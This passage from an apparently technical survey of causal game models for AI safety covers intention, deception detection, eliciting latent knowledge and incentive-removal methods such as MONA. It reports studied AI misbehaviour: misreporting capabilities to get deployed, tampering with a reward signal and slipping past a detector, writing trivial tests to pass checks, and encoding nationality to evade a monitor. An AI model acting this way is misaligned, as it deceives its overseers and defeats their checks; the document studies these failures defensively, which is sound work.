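Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In a standard example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but did not intend to kill him that way. Applying the definition to Louis therefore requires a diagram of the world as he believed it to be.

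### How intention differs from a control incentive

Intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads along the arrows from its decision, through the outcome, to its reward. If such a path exists, the agent intends the outcome for some policy and some choice of payoffs and probabilities for the graph. They prove this only for a single agent with one decision, so an analyst who applies it to a larger system has to hold the other components fixed.

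Control incentives and intention differ once the model is given numbers. A control incentive exists if the agent's influence on a variable makes any difference to its reward, while intention requires that this influence explain why the agent chose its policy over an alternative. The ranker illustrates the difference when the notifier is fixed at its best rule.

| Notification bonus | Ranker's choice and expected reward | Expected reward of the other content if moods stayed as they are | Control incentive on mood? | Does the ranker intend the mood? |
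|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sensational, 8 | Balanced, 3 + 8 = 11 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Balanced, 3.8 | Sensational, 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | Yes | No |

With a bonus of 10, the ranker shows sensational content to agitate users, because it would switch to balanced content if they were going to be just as agitated anyway. With a bonus of 4, the ranker chooses balanced content for the 3 points it earns directly, and the calmer users are a side effect. Guaranteeing their present moods would not make sensational content any more attractive.

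Even with the larger bonus, the ranker intends agitation only in users who would have stayed calm with balanced content. The ranker's choice made no difference to the other agitated users, just as it made none to the sleepers.

An engineer looking for risks before training will prefer the control incentive because it does not depend on the policy the component learns. Intention is more useful after training, for explaining the component's behavior.

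### Testing intentions from behaviour

Nobody can read a causal model directly out of a trained network, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the system responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

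They first applied it to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When experimenters later placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

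They also tried the test on GPT-4, a 2023 model since surpassed by later ones. They told it to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user suggested an apple.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because it refused once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or naming the explosive may have changed how GPT-4 balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, and the first translation may have been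 intentional.

Each conversation was run only once, so they show how to run the test but don't measure how often GPT-4 had any particular intention. The explosive case also illustrates a general problem with testing language models this way, because the experimenter guarantees an outcome by adding words to the prompt, and those words may have other effects.

### From intention to deception

The definition of deception that Ward and three colleagues proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) combines intention with belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and turn it into a program. A signaller deceives a target about a statement if three conditions hold:

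1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the statement.

Belief, like intention, is defined by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false.

Their first example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only after a retreat.

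| Signaller's policy | Signaller's expected reward | Target's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 1 |

When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold for the statement "the signaller is strong". The signaller intends the target to hold back, because if the target were never going to attack, the honest policy would earn 3, which is more than bluffing would earn. The target has a false belief, because it acts as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way. By the same test, it does not believe that it is weak either, which is an odd consequence of defining belief by behaviour.

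An analyst can use the graph to rule out some deception. The first condition requires a path from the signaller's decision, through the target's decision, to the signaller's reward. The second condition cannot hold if the target observes whether the statement is true. The ranker intentionally causes notifications, but it doesn't deceive the notifier about the user's mood, because the notifier observes the mood.

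Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers in the war game and a second game, keeping the target's policy fixed. In the second game, the target has to bet on one of three numbers that only the signaller can see. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The target still does best to trust the signaller, which is right 90% of the time, because a guess would be right only a third of the time. Without any safeguard, the signallers learned to deceive in both games. When the researchers used the three conditions as a filter to reject deceptive policies during training, the signallers learned the best honest policy in both. The filter checks every possible setting, which is feasible only because the games are tiny.

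None of the three conditions requires anyone to say something false. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe a deceptive character in a text-based game that relied on misdirection through true statements rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so checking its facts would have caught very little.

Applying the conditions to language models remains difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a model is deceiving depends on what it believes, which is hard to establish when the model may be playing a role. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran controlled guessing games and stock-trading tasks on two families of open-weight models. Some behaviour looked deceptive but arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. Other interventions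 showed that what the recipient knew could causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. This is stronger evidence than the conversations with GPT-4 because it distinguishes a model that outputs something false from one that responds to how useful it is to mislead someone.

### When agents disagree about the game

The target in the war game can be wrong about a particular signaller, but not about how the game works. It knows the payoffs, the probabilities and the signaller's policy, including that one signaller in ten is bluffing. An ordinary MAID cannot represent a mistake about the game itself, because it requires the diagram to be correct and common knowledge among the agents. Yet much deception involves mistakes of this kind, such as about whether anyone is watching or what a test is for.

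Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, illustrate this with an AI that misunderstands its own evaluation. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its capabilities as high or low, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can already see the AI's capabilities and is really testing its honesty. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest AI, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying the AI.

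The AI believes it is in a different game, in which the human cannot see its capabilities and wants to avoid deploying a powerful system. It therefore always reports low capabilities and expects the human to deploy it every time. In reality, the human rejects it in the 10% of cases where its capabilities are high. The AI's average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, when honesty would have earned it 1. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game, because the AI would do better to be honest in the real game, and the human in the imagined game would not know when to reject it.

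An incomplete-information MAID represents the situation with a set of diagrams, one of which is the real game. Each diagram includes a probability distribution for every agent, which represents how likely that agent thinks each diagram in the set is. Since those diagrams have their own distributions, the structure also records what each agent thinks the others believe. The example needs only two diagrams, the real game and an imagined one. In the real game, the human is certain that the real game is being played, while the AI is certain that the imagined one is. In the imagined game, both are certain that the imagined game is being played.

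Game theorists usually handle such uncertainty by adding a chance node that selects the game, with probabilities on which all agents agree. Beliefs fit this approach only if there is a shared prior $p$ for which

$$p(G') = \sum_{G} P_i(G' \mid G)\, p(G)$$

for every agent $i$ and every game $G'$, where $P_i(G' \mid G)$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to $G'$ when the true game is $G$. The AI gives the real game no probability in either case, so the sum for the real game is zero. The shared prior would have to treat the game that is actually being played as impossible.

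Nash equilibria still exist in these larger models under standard conditions, but they can predict behaviour poorly. Each agent must do its best according to its own beliefs, but it need not expect sensible behaviour from the others. In the example, the human is certain that the imagined game is not real, so an equilibrium can assign the human a random rule in that game. The AI would then expect a human with clear preferences to decide at random.

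Foxabbott and colleagues propose solving a finite chain of beliefs from the bottom up. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects truthful reports. In the game the AI imagines, the human deploys it exactly when it reports low capabilities, so its best response is always to report low capabilities. The real human can predict this, sees the AI's true capabilities, and deploys it only when the report is true.

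The answer can depend on what the modeller assumes at the bottom of the chain. If the AI thought that the human expected it to reverse its reports, the same steps would lead it to always report high capabilities, and the human would deploy it only 10% of the time. An engineer using these diagrams before deployment would therefore need to know what the AI believes about its evaluators, including what it thinks they expect of it.

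### Training an agent to report what it believes

One way to find out would be to train the AI to answer such questions honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use influence diagrams to show why feedback on its answers cannot guarantee honesty. They distinguish the true diagram of the environment from the AI's own diagram. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the true diagram, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's diagram.

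Their example is a model that learns to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, a model that reports its own best judgement gives the same answers and earns the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that stays optimal when conditions change will predict the evaluator instead of answering honestly. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that predicts the evaluator. This second result applies to any training method that has no preference among equally capable agents. It does not rule out honest agents, and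 the researchers suggest that feedback based on a model's internal workings might help.

In these results, the evaluator has a correct model of the world and is limited only in what it can observe. Friedl and colleagues note that modelling an evaluator with mistaken beliefs would require the incomplete-information diagrams of Foxabbott and colleagues.

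## 2023: causal games and the effect of a change that agents can anticipate

Letting the notifier see users' moods raised its expected reward by 0.2 while the ranker stayed frozen, but lowered it by 0.4 once the ranker adapted. Both numbers are correct, because the effect of the change depends on which agents can respond to it. Hammond and colleagues made this dependence explicit in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. They defined a causal game as a MAID whose arrows are causal, and added nodes that represent how each agent picks its decision rule.

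### A node for every rule and every table

An ordinary MAID shows what the notifier observes but has no node for the notifier's decision rule. A mechanised diagram gives every variable one extra parent, called a mechanism node, which represents whatever determines that variable. For a decision, this is the decision rule, written $\Pi$. For a chance or utility node, it is the table of probabilities or payoffs, written $\Theta$. The ranker and notifier's diagram therefore grows from five nodes to ten.

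Mechanism nodes can also have arrows between them. These always point into a decision rule, because agents choose their rules in response to other things, whereas the tables are simply given. The running example has four such arrows:

- $\Pi_N \to \Pi_R$: the ranker's best rule depends on the notifier's rule.
- $\Theta_S \to \Pi_R$: it also depends on how strongly content affects moods.
- $\Theta_{U_R} \to \Pi_R$: it depends on the ranker's own payoffs.
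- $\Theta_{U_N} \to \Pi_N$: the notifier's best rule depends on the notifier's own payoffs.

These arrows point the opposite way from those in the relevance graph, where an arrow from $R$ to $N$ means that the ranker relies on the notifier. In the mechanised diagram, the arrow runs from the notifier's rule to the ranker's rule. Two rules that depend on each other form a cycle, but the ordinary variables still cannot form one.

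The extra nodes reveal effects that the original diagram leaves out. Suppose the notifier's team raises the charge for each message from 1 to 3. The notifier now does better to hold even when a user is agitated, since holding costs it 2 and sending costs 3. The ranker can no longer earn notification credit, so it switches to balanced content, and the share of agitated users falls from 80% to 20%. In the original diagram, no path along the arrows leads from the notifier's reward to the user's mood. In the mechanised diagram, the path is

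$$\Theta_{U_N} \to \Pi_N \to \Pi_R \to R \to S.$$

Causal models usually assume that the mechanisms behind different variables are independent, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. Hammond and colleagues point out that strategic agents break this assumption.

### Rationality relations

The analyst also has to specify how agents choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues do this with a rationality relation for each decision, which lists the rules the agent might choose for given values of the other mechanism nodes. If the ranker plays a best response, its relation is

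$$r_R(\pi_N, \theta) = \arg\max_{\pi_R} EU_R(\pi_R, \pi_N; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the tables. The result is a set because several rules may tie. A set of policies is a rational outcome if every decision rule in it satisfies its relation. When each agent has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

Other relations describe other kinds of agent. Stricter relations produce subgame perfect or trembling-hand perfect equilibria. A looser one might accept any rule whose expected reward is within a fixed amount of the best. The ranker's expected reward is 8 for sensational content and 5 for balanced content, so a ranker that accepted a loss of up to 3 might show either.

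The relation also affects which arrows the diagram needs. The four arrows above assume subgame perfection. A plain best response only has to be optimal for the moods that occur, which depend on the ranker's rule and on $\Theta_S$. The graphical test for plain best responses therefore adds arrows from the ranker's rule and $\Theta_S$ into $\Pi_N$, which creates a cycle between the ranker's and notifier's rules. These extra arrows make no difference with the running example's probabilities, because both moods have some chance of occurring whatever rule the ranker uses. They matter in the variation where balanced content leaves every user calm and sensational content agitates every user, because never sending anything is then a best response only if the ranker agitates nobody.

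In that variation, the share of agitated users is 100% in some equilibria and 0% in others. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a question about a game as a set, with one entry for each rational outcome. An engineer can then check whether users stay calm in every equilibrium, which a guarantee would require, or whether they become agitated in at least one, which is enough to justify a warning. The engineer can also find the worst value, or average the values after choosing a probability for each equilibrium, since the game does not include these probabilities.

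### Changes before and after agents choose

A post-policy intervention changes the system after the agents have fixed their policies. A pre-policy intervention comes earlier, and the agents know about it when they choose. Let $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M})$ be the set of rational outcomes of a game $\mathcal{M}$, let $\mathcal{M}_I$ be the game after a change $I$, and let $x_I$ be the event that $x$ happens under that change. The possible probabilities of $x$ are

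$$\{\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x_I) : \pi \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M})\} \quad \text{(post-policy)},$$

$$\{\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x_I) : \pi \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_I)\} \quad \text{(pre-policy)}.$$

In the first case, the analyst solves the original game and then changes it, while in the second the analyst changes the game before solving it.

Suppose engineers make the notifier hold every message. As a post-policy intervention, this sets the decision $N$ and cuts the arrows into it but leaves both rules unchanged, so the ranker keeps showing sensational content and loses all its notification credit. As a pre-policy intervention, it sets the rule $\Pi_N$. The arrow from $\Pi_N$ to $\Pi_R$ means the ranker's rule can respond to this change, so the ranker switches to balanced content.

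| Change | Ranker's content | Agitated users | Ranker's expected reward | Notifier's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sensational | 80% | 8 | −0.8 |
| Engineers force the notifier to hold after both policies are fixed | Sensational | 80% | 0 | −1.6 |
| Engineers announce the rule first | Balanced | 20% | 3 | −0.4 |

A short trial with a frozen ranker would give the results in the middle row. The notifier's loss would double and users would be no calmer, so its team would probably abandon the rule. If the team kept the rule in place until the ranker retrained, the notifier's loss would fall to half its original value.

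Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds of intervention differ in what agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order of moves within the game. For a trained component, "knowing" about a change can mean that the change was present during training.

### Observing a choice, forcing it and announcing it

Vonk and colleagues use another version of their deterrence game to show that an intervention also differs from an observation. The deterrer is equally likely to be strong or weak, and in the equilibrium they examine, it sends an explicit threat only when it is strong. The adversary attacks only a weak deterrer, whatever the message. The deterrer gets 1 if strong and −1 if weak, so its average payoff when it sends an explicit threat is 1. If its allies force it to send one every time, the average falls to 0, because the threat no longer indicates strength.

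Vonk and colleagues leave out pre-policy interventions because, they say, these have no additional implications for putting the models into practice. But predicting the effect of a change also requires finding out which agents will know about it.

The original hiring example, in which the algorithm sees a worker's degree but not their temperament, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament.

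If the firm learns of the lottery before it sets its hiring rule, a degree carries no information. The firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everyone. The average worker gets 5 for the job minus half of 1.5, the average cost of a degree, which leaves 4.25.

If the lottery is secret, the algorithm keeps its old hiring rule, so the average worker's payoff depends on which equilibrium was in place. In one type of equilibrium, nobody went to university, so the algorithm could have had any rule for graduates. The average worker then gets between 1.75 and 4.25, depending on how likely the algorithm is to hire graduates. The other equilibria give values within the same range.

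In no existing equilibrium do workers choose by lottery, because no worker would do so if the firm were responding optimally. An analyst therefore could not have found the effect of the announced lottery by looking for such an equilibrium.

### Changes that only some agents know about

Many changes are known to some agents but not to others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extended the theory to cover them. In its scheme, no agent sees a post-policy intervention, all agents see a pre-policy intervention, and only some agents see interventions that fall between the two.

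"Reasoning about Causality in Games" proves that an analyst can build any intervention from four operations: fixing how an ordinary variable behaves, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. The analyst orders these operations so that each agent sees the game as it is after some number of steps. At each step, the analyst solves the current game, fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, and applies the next operations.

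A later operation can undo an earlier one, so the method also covers announcements that turn out to be false. Suppose engineers train the ranker alongside a notifier that always holds, and then deploy it with the ordinary notifier. The ranker shows balanced content, and the notifier messages the 20% of users who are agitated. The ranker's expected utility is 5 and the notifier's is −0.2, which is higher than the notifier gets in any row of the table above. However, this is not an equilibrium, and it would end as soon as someone retrained the ranker in the deployed system.

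A reward that only one agent knows about can also backfire. Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Suppose the game's designer decides to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Alice now thinks mutual cooperation is a possible equilibrium, while Bob still defects. If she cooperates half the time, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

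Commitment is also a pre-policy intervention, in which some agents fix their policies in advance and the others observe those policies before choosing. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) applies this idea to people and AI systems.

The notifier can do better than silence if it commits to messaging agitated users slightly less than half the time and never messaging calm users. This stays below the margin of 0.5 at which the ranker switches to sensational content, and it raises the notifier's expected reward from −0.4 to almost −0.3. Engineers would have to enforce this rule, as they would a commitment to silence.

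An intervention can also change which rules depend on each other. If everyone has to go to university, a degree no longer reflects a worker's choice, so the best hiring rule no longer depends on the rule workers would have followed. Mishra and colleagues give graphical conditions under which an intervention removes such a dependence, and they find the smallest number of variables an engineer would have to change to remove it.

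### What would have happened otherwise

After an incident, an investigator may want to know what would have happened in that particular case if something had been different. For example, if a user became agitated after seeing sensational content, the investigator may ask whether balanced content would have left that user calm.

The probability tables aren't enough to answer this. They show that sensational content agitates 80% of users and balanced content 20%, but not whether the same people are in both groups. If sensational content would agitate everyone whom balanced content agitates, then 75% of the users agitated by sensational content would not have been agitated by balanced content. If the two groups don't overlap, none of them would have been. Hammond and colleagues therefore define structural causal games, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and a random term.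 The investigator has to supply these functions, which takes more knowledge than filling in the tables.

If the imagined change would have given agents time to adapt, the investigator also has to decide which equilibrium they would have reached. The simplest approach is to solve the changed game from scratch, but this can discard what the investigator knows about the rules that agents actually followed. The alternative is to keep every rule that the change would not have affected. Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for this second approach but use the simpler one in their paper.

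### A ban on insurance pricing

Hammond and colleagues' most detailed application is to UK home insurance. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged more at renewal, so people who never switched paid the most. The Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator, proposed a ban on charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected fewer customers to switch, switchers to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers to be better off on average.

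The model's three agents are two insurers and a customer. The insurers set prices using algorithms that take the customer's current insurer as an input. The customer then renews, switches or goes without insurance. Hammond and colleagues took most of the numbers from market data for 2013 to 2018. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer, who pays £38 to switch. They classed 72% of customers as savvy, assumed that the rest never switch, and gave the first insurer 60% of customers at the start.

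The ban is a pre-policy intervention because insurers know about it before they set their algorithms. In the diagram, it removes the arrows from the customer's current firm to the two prices. Hammond and colleagues also considered combining the ban with measures that make switching free.

| Scenario | Price for new customers | Price at renewal | Customer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | £206 | £244 | 52 |
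| Ban | £288 at firm one, £250 at firm two | Same as for new customers | 23.12 |
| Ban and free switching | £224 | £224 | 72 |

(The prices in the second row actually give 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = 23.2, so the printed 23.12 is probably a slip.)

In this model, the ban alone leaves customers worse off, contrary to the regulator's expectation. Both firms charge renewing customers more than before. Hammond and colleagues attribute this to the cost of switching and the large share of customers who never switch, which make it more profitable to exploit existing customers than to compete for new ones.

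The ban's effect on switching depends on which equilibria occur before and after it. Before the ban, savvy customers are indifferent between renewing at £244 and paying £206 plus £38 to switch. Depending on which firms' savvy customers switch, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of all customers switch, for an average of 36%. After the ban, the share is 0% or 43.2%, for an average of 21.6%. The reported fall of 14.4 percentage points is the difference between these averages, so it assumes that every equilibrium is equally likely. Switching could instead rise from 0% to 43.2%. Customers' utility falls by the same amount in every case.

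However, the prices under the ban don't appear to be an equilibrium of the model as described. Firm one's savvy customers are indifferent between staying at £288 and switching to firm two at £250. If they switched, firm one could keep them by cutting its price by £1. If they stayed, firm two would serve only its own customers and could charge them up to £296 without losing any. Either way, at least one firm would want to change its price. A £1 cut also rules out the pre-ban outcomes in which customers switch. The £224 price fails a similar check, because at least one firm would earn more by charging its captive customers close to £296. The example shows how to turn a regulator's expectations into precise questions about a game, but its figures are poor evidence about the ban itself.

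The model has only two firms, which have identical costs, and it covers a single period. All customers value a policy equally, and each is either savvy or completely inert. There are no brokers or comparison sites, and the firms never randomise their prices. Hammond and colleagues call the model highly simplified and add that, in a model this small, a pre-policy intervention amounts to little more than solving a second, slightly different game.

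### What an incentive means with several agents

In 2023, Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that the tests for what an optimiser would want to observe or control covered only one agent making one decision. Their priority for future work was to extend the tests to several agents and decisions, which they warned was "by no means trivial". A definition for several agents must specify at least four things.

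Information can help the notifier while the ranker is held fixed but harm the notifier once the ranker adapts. A definition of an incentive therefore has to specify which agents know about the new information or influence and so can respond to it.

It also has to specify whether an agent takes account of how its own rule affects the others. When the notifier cannot see moods, the single-agent test finds no control incentive on mood, but the mechanised diagram contains the path

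$$\Pi_R \to \Pi_N \to N \to U_R.$$

A ranker can benefit from this path if it anticipates the notifier's retraining, but not if it plays an ordinary best response, which treats the notifier's rule as fixed.

An agent can have an incentive in some equilibria but not in others. In the variation where content fully determines mood, the ranker has a control incentive on mood in the equilibrium with sensational content, because agitated users bring it notifications. It has no such incentive in the equilibrium where the notifier never sends anything, because changing the mood would not affect its reward. The value to the notifier of observing moods also depends on the equilibrium. If the notifier could not observe them, it would hold and get 0, because the ranker would show balanced content. When it can observe them, it gets −1 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the second, so the information is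 worth −1 or 0.

If an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one of them can depend on the rules it follows at the others, as in the example of the lock that opens only at 9, 9.

An actor and its critic together learn to reach states with high reward, but testing either one alone reveals no incentive to do so.

Some existing results cover part of this. Pfeffer and Gal's reasoning patterns apply to several agents and have a graphical test, but they identify decisions an agent has a reason to care about, not variables it would benefit from observing or controlling. Ward's 2022 influence incentive must hold whichever best responses the other agents choose, which is one way to deal with multiple equilibria. But it compares payoffs, so an analyst cannot check it from the graph alone. Mishra and colleagues' conditions use the graph, but they concern which rules depend on which others.

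Later safety research has continued to use the single-decision tests. *MONA* (2025) studies a way of training an agent to consider only each action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of that action. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also has control incentives on all the later states and rewards. The proof applies the 2021 test to one action at a time, so it does not cover an overseer that adapts to the agent.

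A limited search of preprints up to late 2026 found no proven graphical test for value of information, response incentives or control incentives when several agents adapt, although one may exist. An engineer who knows the payoffs and probabilities of a small system can instead solve it with and without a proposed change and compare all the equilibria. An engineer who has only the graph can use only the single-agent tests, which assume that the other components do not adapt.

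## 2022 to 2026: changing rewards and observations to remove an incentive

Once a diagram shows that the ranker can increase its reward by agitating users, its designers could add a penalty for each agitated user. But for some variables, nobody can write a sensible reward. For example, a recommender should not steer people's political views, and few designers would want to specify which views it should promote instead. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to remove the incentive to control such a variable without deciding what its value should be.

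### Scoring a component as if one effect had not occurred

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. Besides political views, their examples include the program that computes an agent's reward, a market price that is illegal to manipulate, and a performance measure that another agent uses.

The designers first choose a default action $\bar a$. They then score each possible action $a$ by the reward it would bring if it had all its usual effects, except that the delicate variables $Z$ kept the values they would have had under the default:

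$$U_{a,\, Z_{\bar a}}.$$

This is a path-specific objective. It amounts to deleting the arrows through which the action could reach $Z$. No path then leads from the decision through $Z$ to the reward, so there is no control incentive on $Z$ under the 2021 test.

For the ranker, $Z$ is the user's mood and the default is balanced content. The notifier follows its best rule, which is to message only agitated users.

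| Content | Payment for content | Credit from actual moods | Ordinary score | Credit from moods under balanced content | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Sensational | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The ranker now chooses balanced content, 20% of users become agitated, and the notifier's expected reward rises from −0.8 to −0.2. Both kinds of content earn the same notification credit whatever rule the notifier follows, so balanced content always scores 3 more. Retraining the notifier therefore cannot restore the incentive. However, the proof by Farquhar and colleagues covers only a single agent.

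An agent trained this way can still respond to the delicate variable. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent whose score holds the person's current position fixed takes the long path, unless the person is already in the river, in which case it takes the short one. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average return to 1.43.

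### What the score requires and what harm remains

The designers need an estimate of what the delicate variable would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating it by simulating a policy that the designers trust, by using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or by freezing it at its current value. Whichever method they choose, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly.

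The choice of default can change the result. Suppose that sensational content also earned the ranker 6 in advertising from each agitated user. With balanced content as the default, sensational content would score 6 × 0.2 + 2 = 3.2, less than the 5 for balanced content. With sensational content as the default, sensational content would score 12.8 and balanced content 11, so the ranker would go back to agitating people.

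In the original example, engineers could estimate the default moods by showing balanced content to a random sample of users. They would also need to know the notifier's rule or be able to run the notifier on imagined users. Over several time steps, experiments are generally not enough. Suppose content affects how long people stay in the app, which in turn affects both the ranker's reward and people's later moods. To score sensational content, engineers would need a user who had stayed as long as sensational content would keep them, but whose mood reflected the length of stay under balanced content. No experiment can put one user in both conditions, so the engineers would need a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables behave.

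A path-specific objective also doesn't prevent side effects. If the ranker's designers gave a direct reward of 4 for sensational content and 3 for balanced content, the path-specific scores would be 6 and 5. The ranker would choose sensational content for its higher direct reward, and 80% of users would still become agitated. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which means that an agent's influence is unlikely to do harm when the agent has no incentive to exert it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

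Path-specific scoring was tested in an unstable simulation where recommenders chose articles for ten types of user. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. Over 100 runs, path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still drifted, though, and did so even when a recommender chose articles at random. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

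### Optimising one step at a time

Another approach removes later consequences from the agent's objective and has an overseer judge each action instead. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested an early version in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The agent receives feedback as a score encoded in the distance between two blocks, so it can raise the score by pushing them.

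With approval training, the agent maximises only an overseer's score for its next action, and that score takes long-term effects into account. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but receives the score for another, drawn independently from the same policy. If the action it takes moves the blocks, the false score applies to the other action, so training does not favour the tampering. The table gives results for two learning algorithms, Q-learning first.

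| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector stopped 98% of episodes when the researchers tested it on a separate tampering agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from optimising one step at a time, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The theoretical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the score of every possible action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes many realistic cases.

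*MONA* applies one-step optimisation to language models, without the decoupling. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In state $s$, the agent learns to choose

$$\arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. An ordinary agent would instead maximise the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later ones.

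The theorem about MONA's control incentives follows from the paths in the two diagrams. For an ordinary agent, the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to r_j$$

makes every later state a possible means to a later reward. In MONA's diagram, later rewards are not utilities for the current action. The only paths to a utility run through the next state to the immediate reward or the approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a later trick, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action in front of it.

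The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same step-by-step rewards. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions. Two of the three tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that later models have surpassed.

In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. The researchers told it to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to make much difference. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

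The second task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering a monitor that looked for references to nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap changed its score little.

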